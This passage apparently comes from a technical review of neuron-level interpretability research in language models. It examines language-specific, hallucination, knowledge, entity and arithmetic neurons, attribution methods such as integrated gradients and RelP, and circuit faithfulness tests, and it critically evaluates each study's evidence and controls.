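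A neuron active on 45% of French tokens and 2.5% of both English and Chinese tokens has rescaled values of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and a LAPE of about 0.39. A neuron equally active in all three languages has a LAPE of about 1.10. Tang and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, after excluding those that are not often active in any language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages can still count as specific to each of them.

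Tang and colleagues disrupted each language's neurons in LLaMA-2 and BLOOM and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text in every language. This is the right kind of test for a specific function, because disrupting neurons specific to French should worsen predictions of French text much more than predictions of Chinese text. Tang and colleagues conclude that such neurons are the key to the models' multilingual abilities.

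Languages differ in how many language-specific neurons they have. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), which compares LAPE neurons with a baseline set, found the fewest for English and very high proportions for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some models. Disrupting all of a language's neurons could therefore do more damage in one language than in another simply because it has more of them. A fair control needs the same number of neurons for each language, from the same layers.

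The label can also be wrong even when the damage is limited to one language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies LAPE and argues that models organise languages more by their writing system than by their grammar. A neuron that matters only for Russian in a test with English, French and Chinese may be specific to Cyrillic letters rather than to Russian. Testing it on Bulgarian, or on Russian written in Latin letters, could distinguish the two.

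### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They measured how much each MLP neuron contributed to its layer's output while a model answered trivia questions, then trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to tell false answers from correct ones. Fewer than one neuron in 1,000 kept a non-zero weight. In Mistral-7B, a probe on these neurons predicted hallucinations with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. The advantage held for most other models and question sets, though in Llama-3.1-8B random neurons did better on questions about things that don't exist.

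Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the neurons that predicted false answers by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give up correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons control "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. But amplification might also have changed all four behaviours by damaging the model's judgement in general. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that strong amplification may push activations outside their normal range, and in some models compliance temporarily fell as the factor increased. Amplifying random neurons by the same amounts would help distinguish these explanations.

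Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, and included random neurons from the same layers in the intervention:

| Model and questions | Intact | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

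Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a significantly larger effect than random ones, but their significance test compares the selected neurons with the intact model, not with random neurons. In Gemma, random neurons account for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost.

The direction of the effect is also surprising, because switching these neurons off should have made the answers more accurate if they cause hallucinations. The result could still fit Gao and colleagues' explanation if the models refused to answer more often, since the scoring counted refusals as wrong. The effects may also have been small because Cavus and colleagues selected every neuron with a non-zero weight, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only those with positive weights. Cavus and colleagues may therefore have included neurons that predict correct answers.

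Cavus and colleagues' strongest finding is that 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron that was not selected. The L1 penalty may therefore have picked almost arbitrarily among similar neurons. When they switched to an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons remained among the top-ranked ones. The selected neurons can therefore predict hallucinations well without being a unique set of hallucination neurons.

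### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary, meaning that the model cannot produce the behaviour on the tested inputs without it. Giving a neuron its value from another text tests whether that change is sufficient to change the output, with the rest of the model still working normally. The two tests can give opposite answers:

| The output equals | Switch off one of two active neurons | Switch on one of two inactive neurons |
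|---|---|---|
| The larger activation | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| The smaller activation | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Each neuron in the first row is sufficient but not necessary, so a study that only ablates single neurons would miss both. In the second row, both neurons are necessary but neither is sufficient, so a study that only swaps in new values one neuron at a time could miss them.

The same applies to groups of neurons. In GPT-2 Small, swapping 4% of the neurons was enough to match the total effect of changing "nurse" to "man". This does not show that those neurons are necessary, because a different group might have the same effect. Testing whether they are necessary would mean changing the text to "man" while holding the 4% at their "nurse" values, which is the direct effect in the formulas above. If "he" still became much more likely, the information must also reach the output through other neurons.

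Being necessary for a task is not enough to justify a neuron's label either. If removing a neuron ruins all of a model's predictions, the neuron is necessary for subject-verb agreement, but also for everything else. LSTM unit 988 is a better candidate for the name "singular unit", because zeroing it seriously reduced accuracy only on difficult sentences with singular subjects.

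## Attribution and the neurons that hold facts

Ablating BERT base's 36,864 MLP neurons one at a time takes as many runs of the model for every prompt. Attribution methods estimate all these effects together, using gradients. The gradient of an output F, such as the probability of the right answer, is the rate at which F changes as a neuron's activation a changes. One run of the model and one pass backwards through it give the gradients for all neurons. The simplest score multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient:

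score = a × ∂F/∂a

If F changes at a constant rate with the neuron's activation, this score is exactly how much F falls when the activation is set to zero. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.1 would account for 0.3 of F.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The estimate fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose F = min(a, 1) and a = 3. Setting the neuron to zero lowers F from 1 to 0, so its effect is 1. But a small change around 3 leaves F at 1, so the gradient is 0, which makes the score 0.

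Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use an equivalent function to argue against plain gradients. Their alternative, integrated gradients, moves the activation in steps from a baseline a′ to its real value and averages the gradients on the way:

score = (a − a′) × average of ∂F/∂a between a′ and a

The gradient is 1 for the first third of the path from the baseline of 0 to 3, and 0 for the rest. Its average is 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the true effect.

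If only one neuron moves, the exact score always equals the effect of replacing its activation with the baseline, so one might as well ablate it. The method saves time only when many neurons move together. Their scores then add up to the effect of changing all of them, and they can expose redundant neurons that single ablations miss. For example, if F = min(a + b, 1) and both activations are 1:

| Method | Score of a | Score of b |
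|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, one neuron at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both moved from zero together | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging over steps takes several backward passes and is only approximate, which is why Arora and colleagues switched to a method that needs one.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used integrated gradients to look for MLP neurons in BERT base that express particular facts. They searched for the neurons behind each of 27,738 facts as follows:

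1. Write the fact as several differently worded prompts with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". There were about nine per fact.
2. For each prompt, score the neurons at the blank by integrated gradients from zero, with the probability of the right answer ("Dublin") as the output.
3. Keep the neurons that score more than a fifth of the highest score.
4. Of these, keep only the ones that most of the prompts share, to remove neurons that respond to the wording.

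The formula in Dai and colleagues' paper varies one neuron at a time, which would take over six million steps per fact. Each fact took only 13.3 seconds to process, so they presumably varied many neurons together.

They found 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. This average is weak evidence of how concentrated facts are, because they adjusted the threshold in step 4 until each relation (such as "capital of") had between 2 and 5 neurons per fact. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09.

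To test the neurons, they set them to zero or doubled them and measured the relative change in the right answer's probability:

| Neurons | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by integrated gradients | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Chosen by activation alone | −1.47% | −1.27% |

A drop of 29% would lower a probability of 50% to about 35.5%. Some drop was to be expected, since the score estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero.

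Text from the web provides a more independent test. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, with the answer blanked out. It was 0.019 on sentences chosen only for mentioning the first half, with a random word blanked out. But the two groups also differ in the kind of word that is missing, so a neuron that responds to any blank where a city name belongs would show the same difference without holding any fact about Ireland.

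### Updating and erasing facts

Dai and colleagues also tried to change BERT's answers by rewriting the output vectors o of about four neurons per fact:

new o = o − t + 8t′

Here t and t′ are BERT's word vectors for the old and new answers. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, and in another 14.1% the prediction changed to something else. The same edit to random neurons never succeeded.

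This is weak evidence that the neurons held the original facts. Once a neuron's output vector contains 8t′, the neuron pushes BERT towards the new answer whenever it is active, whatever it did before. Many randomly chosen neurons are probably almost inactive at the blank, so editing them has little effect. A better control would be to edit other neurons that are just as active on the same prompt.

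To erase a whole relation, they zeroed the output vectors of the 20 neurons that occurred most often among its facts. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a model gives to the right answer:

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
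| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The damage is fairly specific, but the facts are far from erased. BERT could hardly predict the birthplaces even before the damage, since a perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a probability of about 0.07%. For citizenship, which it predicted best, the typical probability fell only from about 3.6% to 2.6%.

### The same search applied to grammar

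Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar instead of facts. They blanked out "those" in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and looked for neurons that help BERT choose between singular and plural. They found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that".

Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of plural words that were not part of the search, such as "two" and "several". But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns yet can go with a singular one ("scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues infer that such neurons track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

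Suppressing the neurons also had little effect on BERT's final output, reversing its choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation of two other models in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

They tested symmetry and paraphrase on a different editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of an MLP block without singling out a few neurons. After they used ROME to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In another test, they made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

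The second failure is more informative. Rome really is the capital of Italy, so "Italy" is a reasonable answer even after a successful edit. A model could also store the two directions of a fact separately, in which case changing one would leave the other intact even if the researchers had located the first perfectly.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns", not knowledge, and that the knowledge-neuron account is at best an oversimplification.

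### Neurons that depend on the question

Knowledge neurons may still play a part in recalling facts, despite these results. A search that finds neurons for grammar can also find neurons that help recall facts, and a neuron can contribute to an answer without determining it.

The defenders' best reply drops the assumption that each fact has a fixed set of neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) finds many facts that don't fit it. The paper proposes that neurons belong to a particular question about a fact, and that the model selects among them as it answers. A fact-erasing method based on this idea did 8% and 9% better than two alternatives on Llama-3-8B.

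This would explain why edits often fail to carry over to new wording, but it also supports much of the criticism. If "toothache" and "tooth pain" rely on different neurons, each set of neurons links certain words to an answer, which is close to what Niu and colleagues mean by a token expression pattern.

The broader claim that MLP blocks store facts is easier to defend. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still describes the studies that locate and edit facts as strong evidence for it. But MLP blocks could store facts even if no fact has its own neurons.

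### High scores for the same neurons on every fact

*Darkness Visible* (2026) applied Dai and colleagues' scoring to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". If the top neurons stored single facts, they should have differed from prompt to prompt. Three of the eight (1611, 2044 and 2910) are also among the five neurons that Niu and colleagues found for masculine pronouns in GPT-2.

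Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 points on average. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons push the model towards function words, and that integrated gradients identify neurons that influence the output, which are not necessarily the ones that store the fact.

The increase is puzzling, however, because setting a neuron with a high positive score to zero should lower the probability. Either the ranking ignored the sign of the scores, or the neurons have a different effect as a group. The experiment is also small, and it doesn't explain why Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between relations in BERT.

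The zero baseline may be one reason the same neurons keep appearing. Like zero ablation, it counts a neuron's whole activation, including the part that is the same on every text. A neuron strongly active on all text can therefore outrank one that responds only to Ireland. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral baseline, such as a black image for an image classifier, but zero is not neutral for a neuron whose activation is rarely near zero.

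### Attribution in GPT-style models

Integrated gradients are expensive for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no gradients. They take the residual stream x just before the MLP block adds its output, add one neuron's contribution, and apply the unembedding directly, as if no layers followed:

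score = log p(answer, from x + a × o) − log p(answer, from x)

They tested several scores on questions about languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. For each sentence, they zeroed the ten MLP neurons with the highest scores and measured the average probability of the right answer:

| How they chose the ten neurons | GPT-2 Large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 7.1% | 21.5% |
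| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Length of output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Ten neurons out of about 352,000 in Llama-7B accounted for more than half of the answer's probability. The comparison did not include integrated gradients or single ablations, so it doesn't show that the new score is better than either method.

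In a larger test, Yu and Ananiadou zeroed 100 MLP neurons and 200 coordinates inside attention heads, again chosen separately for each sentence. The probability fell by more than 99% in both models, compared with 0.14% when they zeroed the same number chosen at random.

The other neurons also contribute a lot. For questions about languages in Llama-7B, the positive scores of MLP neurons added up to 77.4, but the total over all neurons was only 2.5 because negative scores from other neurons nearly cancelled them out. The scores of the top 100 neurons added up to 6.4, which is more than the net total but only about 8% of the positive contributions.

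Some of the high-scoring neurons clearly don't hold a single fact. One in GPT-2 Large promotes Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and several other countries, so it can help the model answer with a country, but not choose the right one. Yu and Ananiadou also looked for earlier MLP neurons that help activate the important attention coordinates. Zeroing 1,000 of these neurons per sentence lowered the answer's probability by about 95%, but the words most of them promote have no recognisable theme.

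The choice of metric also affects which layers the neurons seem to be in. In Llama-7B, ranking by the increase in probability selected neurons only from layer 23 upwards, while ranking by the increase in log probability also selected them from layers 17 to 22. Raising an answer's probability from 0.1% to 1% adds 0.9 percentage points and increases the log probability by 2.3, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 10 points but increases the log probability by only 0.18. Ranking by the increase in probability therefore favours neurons in the last layers, where the answer is already likely.

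Another problem is that a neuron can make the right answer and wrong ones more likely together. Suppose a neuron raises "Paris" from 20% to 30% and "Lyon" from 10% to 15%. Dai and colleagues' method credits it with the ten-point increase, although "Paris" is still twice as likely as "Lyon". Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) criticise the method for this reason in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. They use multiple-choice questions to measure the right option's probability relative to the wrong ones, which would give this neuron a score of zero. They also look for neurons that hinder the right answer, which a search for the highest scores misses.

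### Few neurons or many

The strongest recent evidence for single neurons concerns people and places, not individual facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one entity whatever the text says about it. They recorded activations at the end of a name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked neurons by how strong and consistent the response was:

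score = (mean of z)² / standard deviation of z

Here z is the activation in standard deviations above the neuron's average on unrelated prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 well-known entities.

Yona and colleagues then multiplied each neuron's activation by factors down to −3. For the Barack Obama neuron, a factor of −3 reduced a measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed their test for a selective effect.

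They also replaced names with "X", gave the model an average entity vector at that position, and activated one neuron. On questions the model could answer when given the real name, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. With the average vector alone, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8%.

These are large effects for one neuron, but the interventions were extreme. Multiplying by −3 reverses the activation's sign and triples its size, which is a much bigger change than removing it. In the second experiment, Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity, up to a factor of 200, and used the best one. The causal effects were also weaker in the other models they tested.

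The neurons don't always identify an entity, either. Misspellings of "Barack Obama" and translations of "Paris" mostly led to the same neuron as the original name, which suggests that these neurons respond to more than a particular string of letters. But Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid are listed with the same neuron, as are Troy and Helen of Troy. In both pairs, the names end in the same word.

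Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, argue that factual recall is spread across layers. To test which layers have to process the name in a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process "Angela Merkel" and gave the others activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", the other layers didn't need to process the name.

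Across 2,000 facts per model, the smallest sets of layers Hochman and colleagues found averaged about six layers in Llama-3.1-8B and eight in Qwen3-8B, counting the word embedding as a layer. For just over 80% of facts in each model, a different and usually deeper set of layers also worked. The researchers don't know whether the models use these alternatives when nobody intervenes.

The two studies can both be right. A neuron that affects many facts about Obama can be a narrow point of access to information that later layers store in a distributed form, which is how Yona and colleagues interpret their results. The layer experiments also don't show how many neurons each layer uses. But the alternatives in deeper layers suggest that early neurons are not always the only way to reach a fact, at least in the models Hochman and colleagues tested.

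### Locating a fact and changing it

Many studies edit the neurons they identify to check that they found the right ones. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary, that it was the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the attribution is stronger.

Hochman and colleagues suggest why the success of an edit can fail to show where a fact is stored. If several layers have to transform a name before the model can retrieve a fact, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, even one that doesn't store the fact. An edit to neurons that do hold the fact could also fail if the model can retrieve it by another route. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to make the same edit in many places and check whether it works better where attribution scores are higher.

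## Small groups of neurons that carry out a computation

In studies of circuits, researchers rank neurons by attribution, keep the top ones, and use ablation to check whether this group accounts for the behaviour.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues judge a circuit by two scores, both based on a measure m of the behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, m is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one, such as "have" minus "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ablate a neuron by fixing its activation at its average value.

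faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite its name, completeness is better when it is lower, because it measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit. Suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If m is 4.6 with the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. If m is 1.4 with the circuit ablated, its completeness is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.1.

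Both scores are needed because activations can be redundant. If an output equals the larger of two equal activations, A and B, then a circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, the worst value, because B still produces the same output when A is removed.

### RelP: one backward pass through a simplified model

The subject-verb agreement experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and four sentence templates. For each template, Arora and colleagues ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in the subject's number, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. With their first method, integrated gradients with ten steps, circuits built from MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from the MLP blocks' compressed outputs. This fits the argument that only the neurons have a privileged basis.

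Circuits built from SAE features were still somewhat smaller, but the gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching (RelP). They developed this method at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, who presented it in *RelP* (2025).

Plain gradients become noisy in deep models, where a signal passes through many nonlinear steps. RelP runs the model normally, then treats three kinds of quantity as constants, fixed at the values they had in that run:

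- the divisor in each normalisation step
- the attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from the others
- the factor, between 0 and 1, by which SiLU multiplies the gate

The backward pass then goes through this simplified model:

score = (a − a′) × gradient of m in the simplified model

Here a′ is the neuron's activation on the other sentence of the pair, or zero if there is no pair.

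A gated neuron multiplies two inputs, gate and up, so multiplying each input by its gradient counts the result twice. For example, with a gate of 2 and an up value of 1.5, the activation is about 2.64, but each input would get a score of 2.64, for a total of 5.28. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication, so that each input gets 1.32 and the scores add up to the activation.

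Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked such estimates against the real effects of swapping activations between 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must name the person who receives an object. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the real effects, compared with 0.006 for plain gradients. But on a benchmark that ranks connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks in Llama 3.1, Arora and colleagues found the same average error, 0.08, for RelP and for the best method based on plain gradients.

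Because these quantities are frozen, RelP leaves out a neuron's effects on attention patterns and on the normalisation divisor. Entropy neurons work largely through that divisor, so RelP would underestimate the importance of many of them. Arora and colleagues guard against such errors by running the final ablation tests on the original model.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Circuits found with RelP needed only around 200 MLP neurons for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as many as circuits of SAE features needed. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so the same neuron can appear several times in a circuit. For a six-token prompt, the 200 are selected from about 2.75 million candidates.

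They also examined a larger circuit of 500 neurons for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the circuit contains mostly middle-layer neurons related to whether a noun is singular or plural. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for example, is active on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", where the model has to predict the verb, the circuit contains mostly late-layer neurons related to verb forms and pronouns. No single neuron has to hold the subject's number until the verb, as expected in a transformer.

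The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. So a list of 200 neurons is still far from a diagram a person could follow.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. For the Dallas question, they kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They excluded 12 neurons that appear in every circuit, whatever the task, which left 257.

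From these they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

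One neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, also had a consistent effect across the 50 questions. In most of them, changing its strength could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, and that a single neuron can affect the second step.

The six groups are weaker evidence. They match categories that other researchers had already found in a different model. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, and more than 90% of the circuit has no described role. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues also chose a separate factor for each group, so it would help to know how often random groups from the same circuit change the answer when their factors can be chosen freely too. *ADAG*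 removes most of the manual work by grouping and describing the neurons automatically.

### Addition as a collection of rough rules

Arithmetic is a useful test case because researchers know the right answer and can vary the inputs systematically. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226−68=" in Llama3-8B and three other models, and ranked neurons by swapping in activations from other prompts. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each of the last 16 layers were together enough to account for most of the model's performance on a given operation.

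Most of these neurons seem to follow a simple rule. One is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, when it has a particular digit in a particular place, or when both operands are equal. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

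For 18 + 4, this would work roughly as follows:

1. At the token "18", some first-layer neurons detect simple properties of the number. Neuron 8969, for example, is active on numbers that end in 8.
2. Attention heads copy information about 18, 4 and the plus sign to the final token, "=".
3. At "=", many neurons in the later layers each respond to a property of the operands or the result, and some raise the scores of all the numbers that fit.

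With three simplified rules, each adding one point, the scores might look like this:

| Rule | 12 | 21 | 22 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 20 and 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The result ends in 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

No rule picks out 22 alone, but 22 gets the highest total.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule, but their criterion was lenient for broad rules. For a rule covering k prompts, they counted a neuron as a match if at least 60% of the k prompts that activated it most fitted the rule. Half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on evenness would score about 50% on that rule. The 60% threshold is demanding for narrow rules, such as those for a particular last digit.

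The ablations are more convincing. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. Zeroing the neurons for several of the rules that apply to a prompt did far more damage than zeroing the same number of neurons for rules that don't. Prompts the model answered incorrectly had more matching neurons on average than those it answered correctly, but those neurons promoted the right answer slightly less. The model's mistakes therefore don't seem to come from a shortage of rules.

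### Addition on circles

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for a small subspace of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream that carries the result of a sum. They searched for directions along which swapping in the values from another prompt changes the model's answer. The sum appeared in the subspace just after the MLP block of layer 18. In that block, 28 of the 14,336 neurons had output vectors pointing strongly into the subspace.

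These neurons respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. One can picture each period as a clock face. On a face with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n / T, and numbers that differ by a multiple of T share the same place:

| Period | Angle of 22 | Numbers at the same angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
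| 10 | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |

For 18 + 4, several neurons with the same period each add an arrow to the clock face for that period. Each neuron's fixed output vector sets the arrow's direction, and its activation sets the arrow's length. The sum of the arrows points at roughly the correct angle for 22.

The gated design helps these neurons combine the two inputs. In questions about the time, the gate of neuron 8887 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its up input responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The neuron multiplies the two, so it responds to combinations such as 15 + 6, where the sum also leaves a remainder of 1.

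All four periods in the table divide 20, so neurons with these periods can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42. Neurons with periods of 50 and 100 should be able to, but they were almost inactive on the prompt "four hours after 18:00", so information about the rough size of the sum must come from elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods.

### The same neurons for months, weekdays and hours

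Feucht and colleagues found that a model works out "six months after August" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14 and only later turning 14 into February, rather than by moving around a circle with 12 positions, as one might expect. When they copied the result subspace from this question into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, more than 60% of such swaps produced the expected sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Swaps in the other direction made the model name the expected month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time.

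They also zeroed the 28 neurons, and then did the reverse, zeroing every other neuron in layer 18:

| Task | Intact model | 28 neurons at zero | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

(The last three rows cover questions that add at most one full cycle.)

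The neurons are clearly important for all four tasks, and within layer 18 they are nearly sufficient. But accuracy stays well above chance without them, so the model has other ways to get some answers. The account also fits weekdays less well, because the swaps worked as expected only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1. Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

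Many wrong answers seem to arise after the addition. Among month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swaps revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases.

### Whether the two accounts of addition conflict

The two accounts mostly agree about single neurons. A neuron with a period of 10 that peaks on sums ending in 2 also follows the rule "the result ends in 2". One of Nikankin and colleagues' example neurons responds when both operands leave a remainder of 2 after division by five, much like the neurons with period 5. The range rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe could supply the approximate size of the result, which the short periods don't determine.

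The studies also cover different stretches of the computation. The 28 neurons are in one layer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues looked at everything from the middle of the model to the output, where it has to turn the sum into a word. Arora and colleagues' results fit between the two. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, neuron 11237 in layer 28 had an average attribution of 3.67% on sums ending in 2 and 0.00% on all others. It could help turn the sum from layer 18 into the token "22". (Its automatic description doesn't mention last digits, and nor do those of the similar neurons.)

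The disagreement is about how the neurons are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules and argue that periodic features are only part of it. Feucht and colleagues found neurons that work together in groups and serve tasks with no visible numbers, which looks more like a general procedure. For layer 18, Feucht and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because there would be no reason to expect output vectors arranged around circles if the neurons implemented a loose collection of rules. But their experiments cover only addition. Nikankin and colleagues found that two operations shared, on average, only 54% of their combined top neurons, so division may not have a similarly organised mechanism.

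### Finding groups without choosing a task

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the behaviour first. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that the model uses together on ordinary text:

1. Run the model on ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about half a million chosen for particular skills.
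2. At the last token of each prompt, score every neuron by the size of its activation × gradient, with the log probability of the model's top prediction as the output. Keep the top five neurons in each layer.
3. Build a graph that links two neurons if they appear in the same top lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
4. Divide the graph into densely connected groups, called communities, at six levels of coarseness. Keep those with at most 128 neurons.

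They set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which appeared in the top lists for more than 20% of prompts. To check step 2, they compared its rankings for layer 18 with Feucht and colleagues' neurons. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for weekdays.

Shilov and colleagues then tested the communities on ten million new prompts. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, where p is a token's original probability and q its probability after the intervention:

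KL = Σ p log(p / q), summed over all tokens

If the model was originally certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means that it fell to 50%. A community explains its layers' contribution on a prompt only if it passes three tests in the same set of layers:

| Test | MLP neurons set to zero | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
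| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

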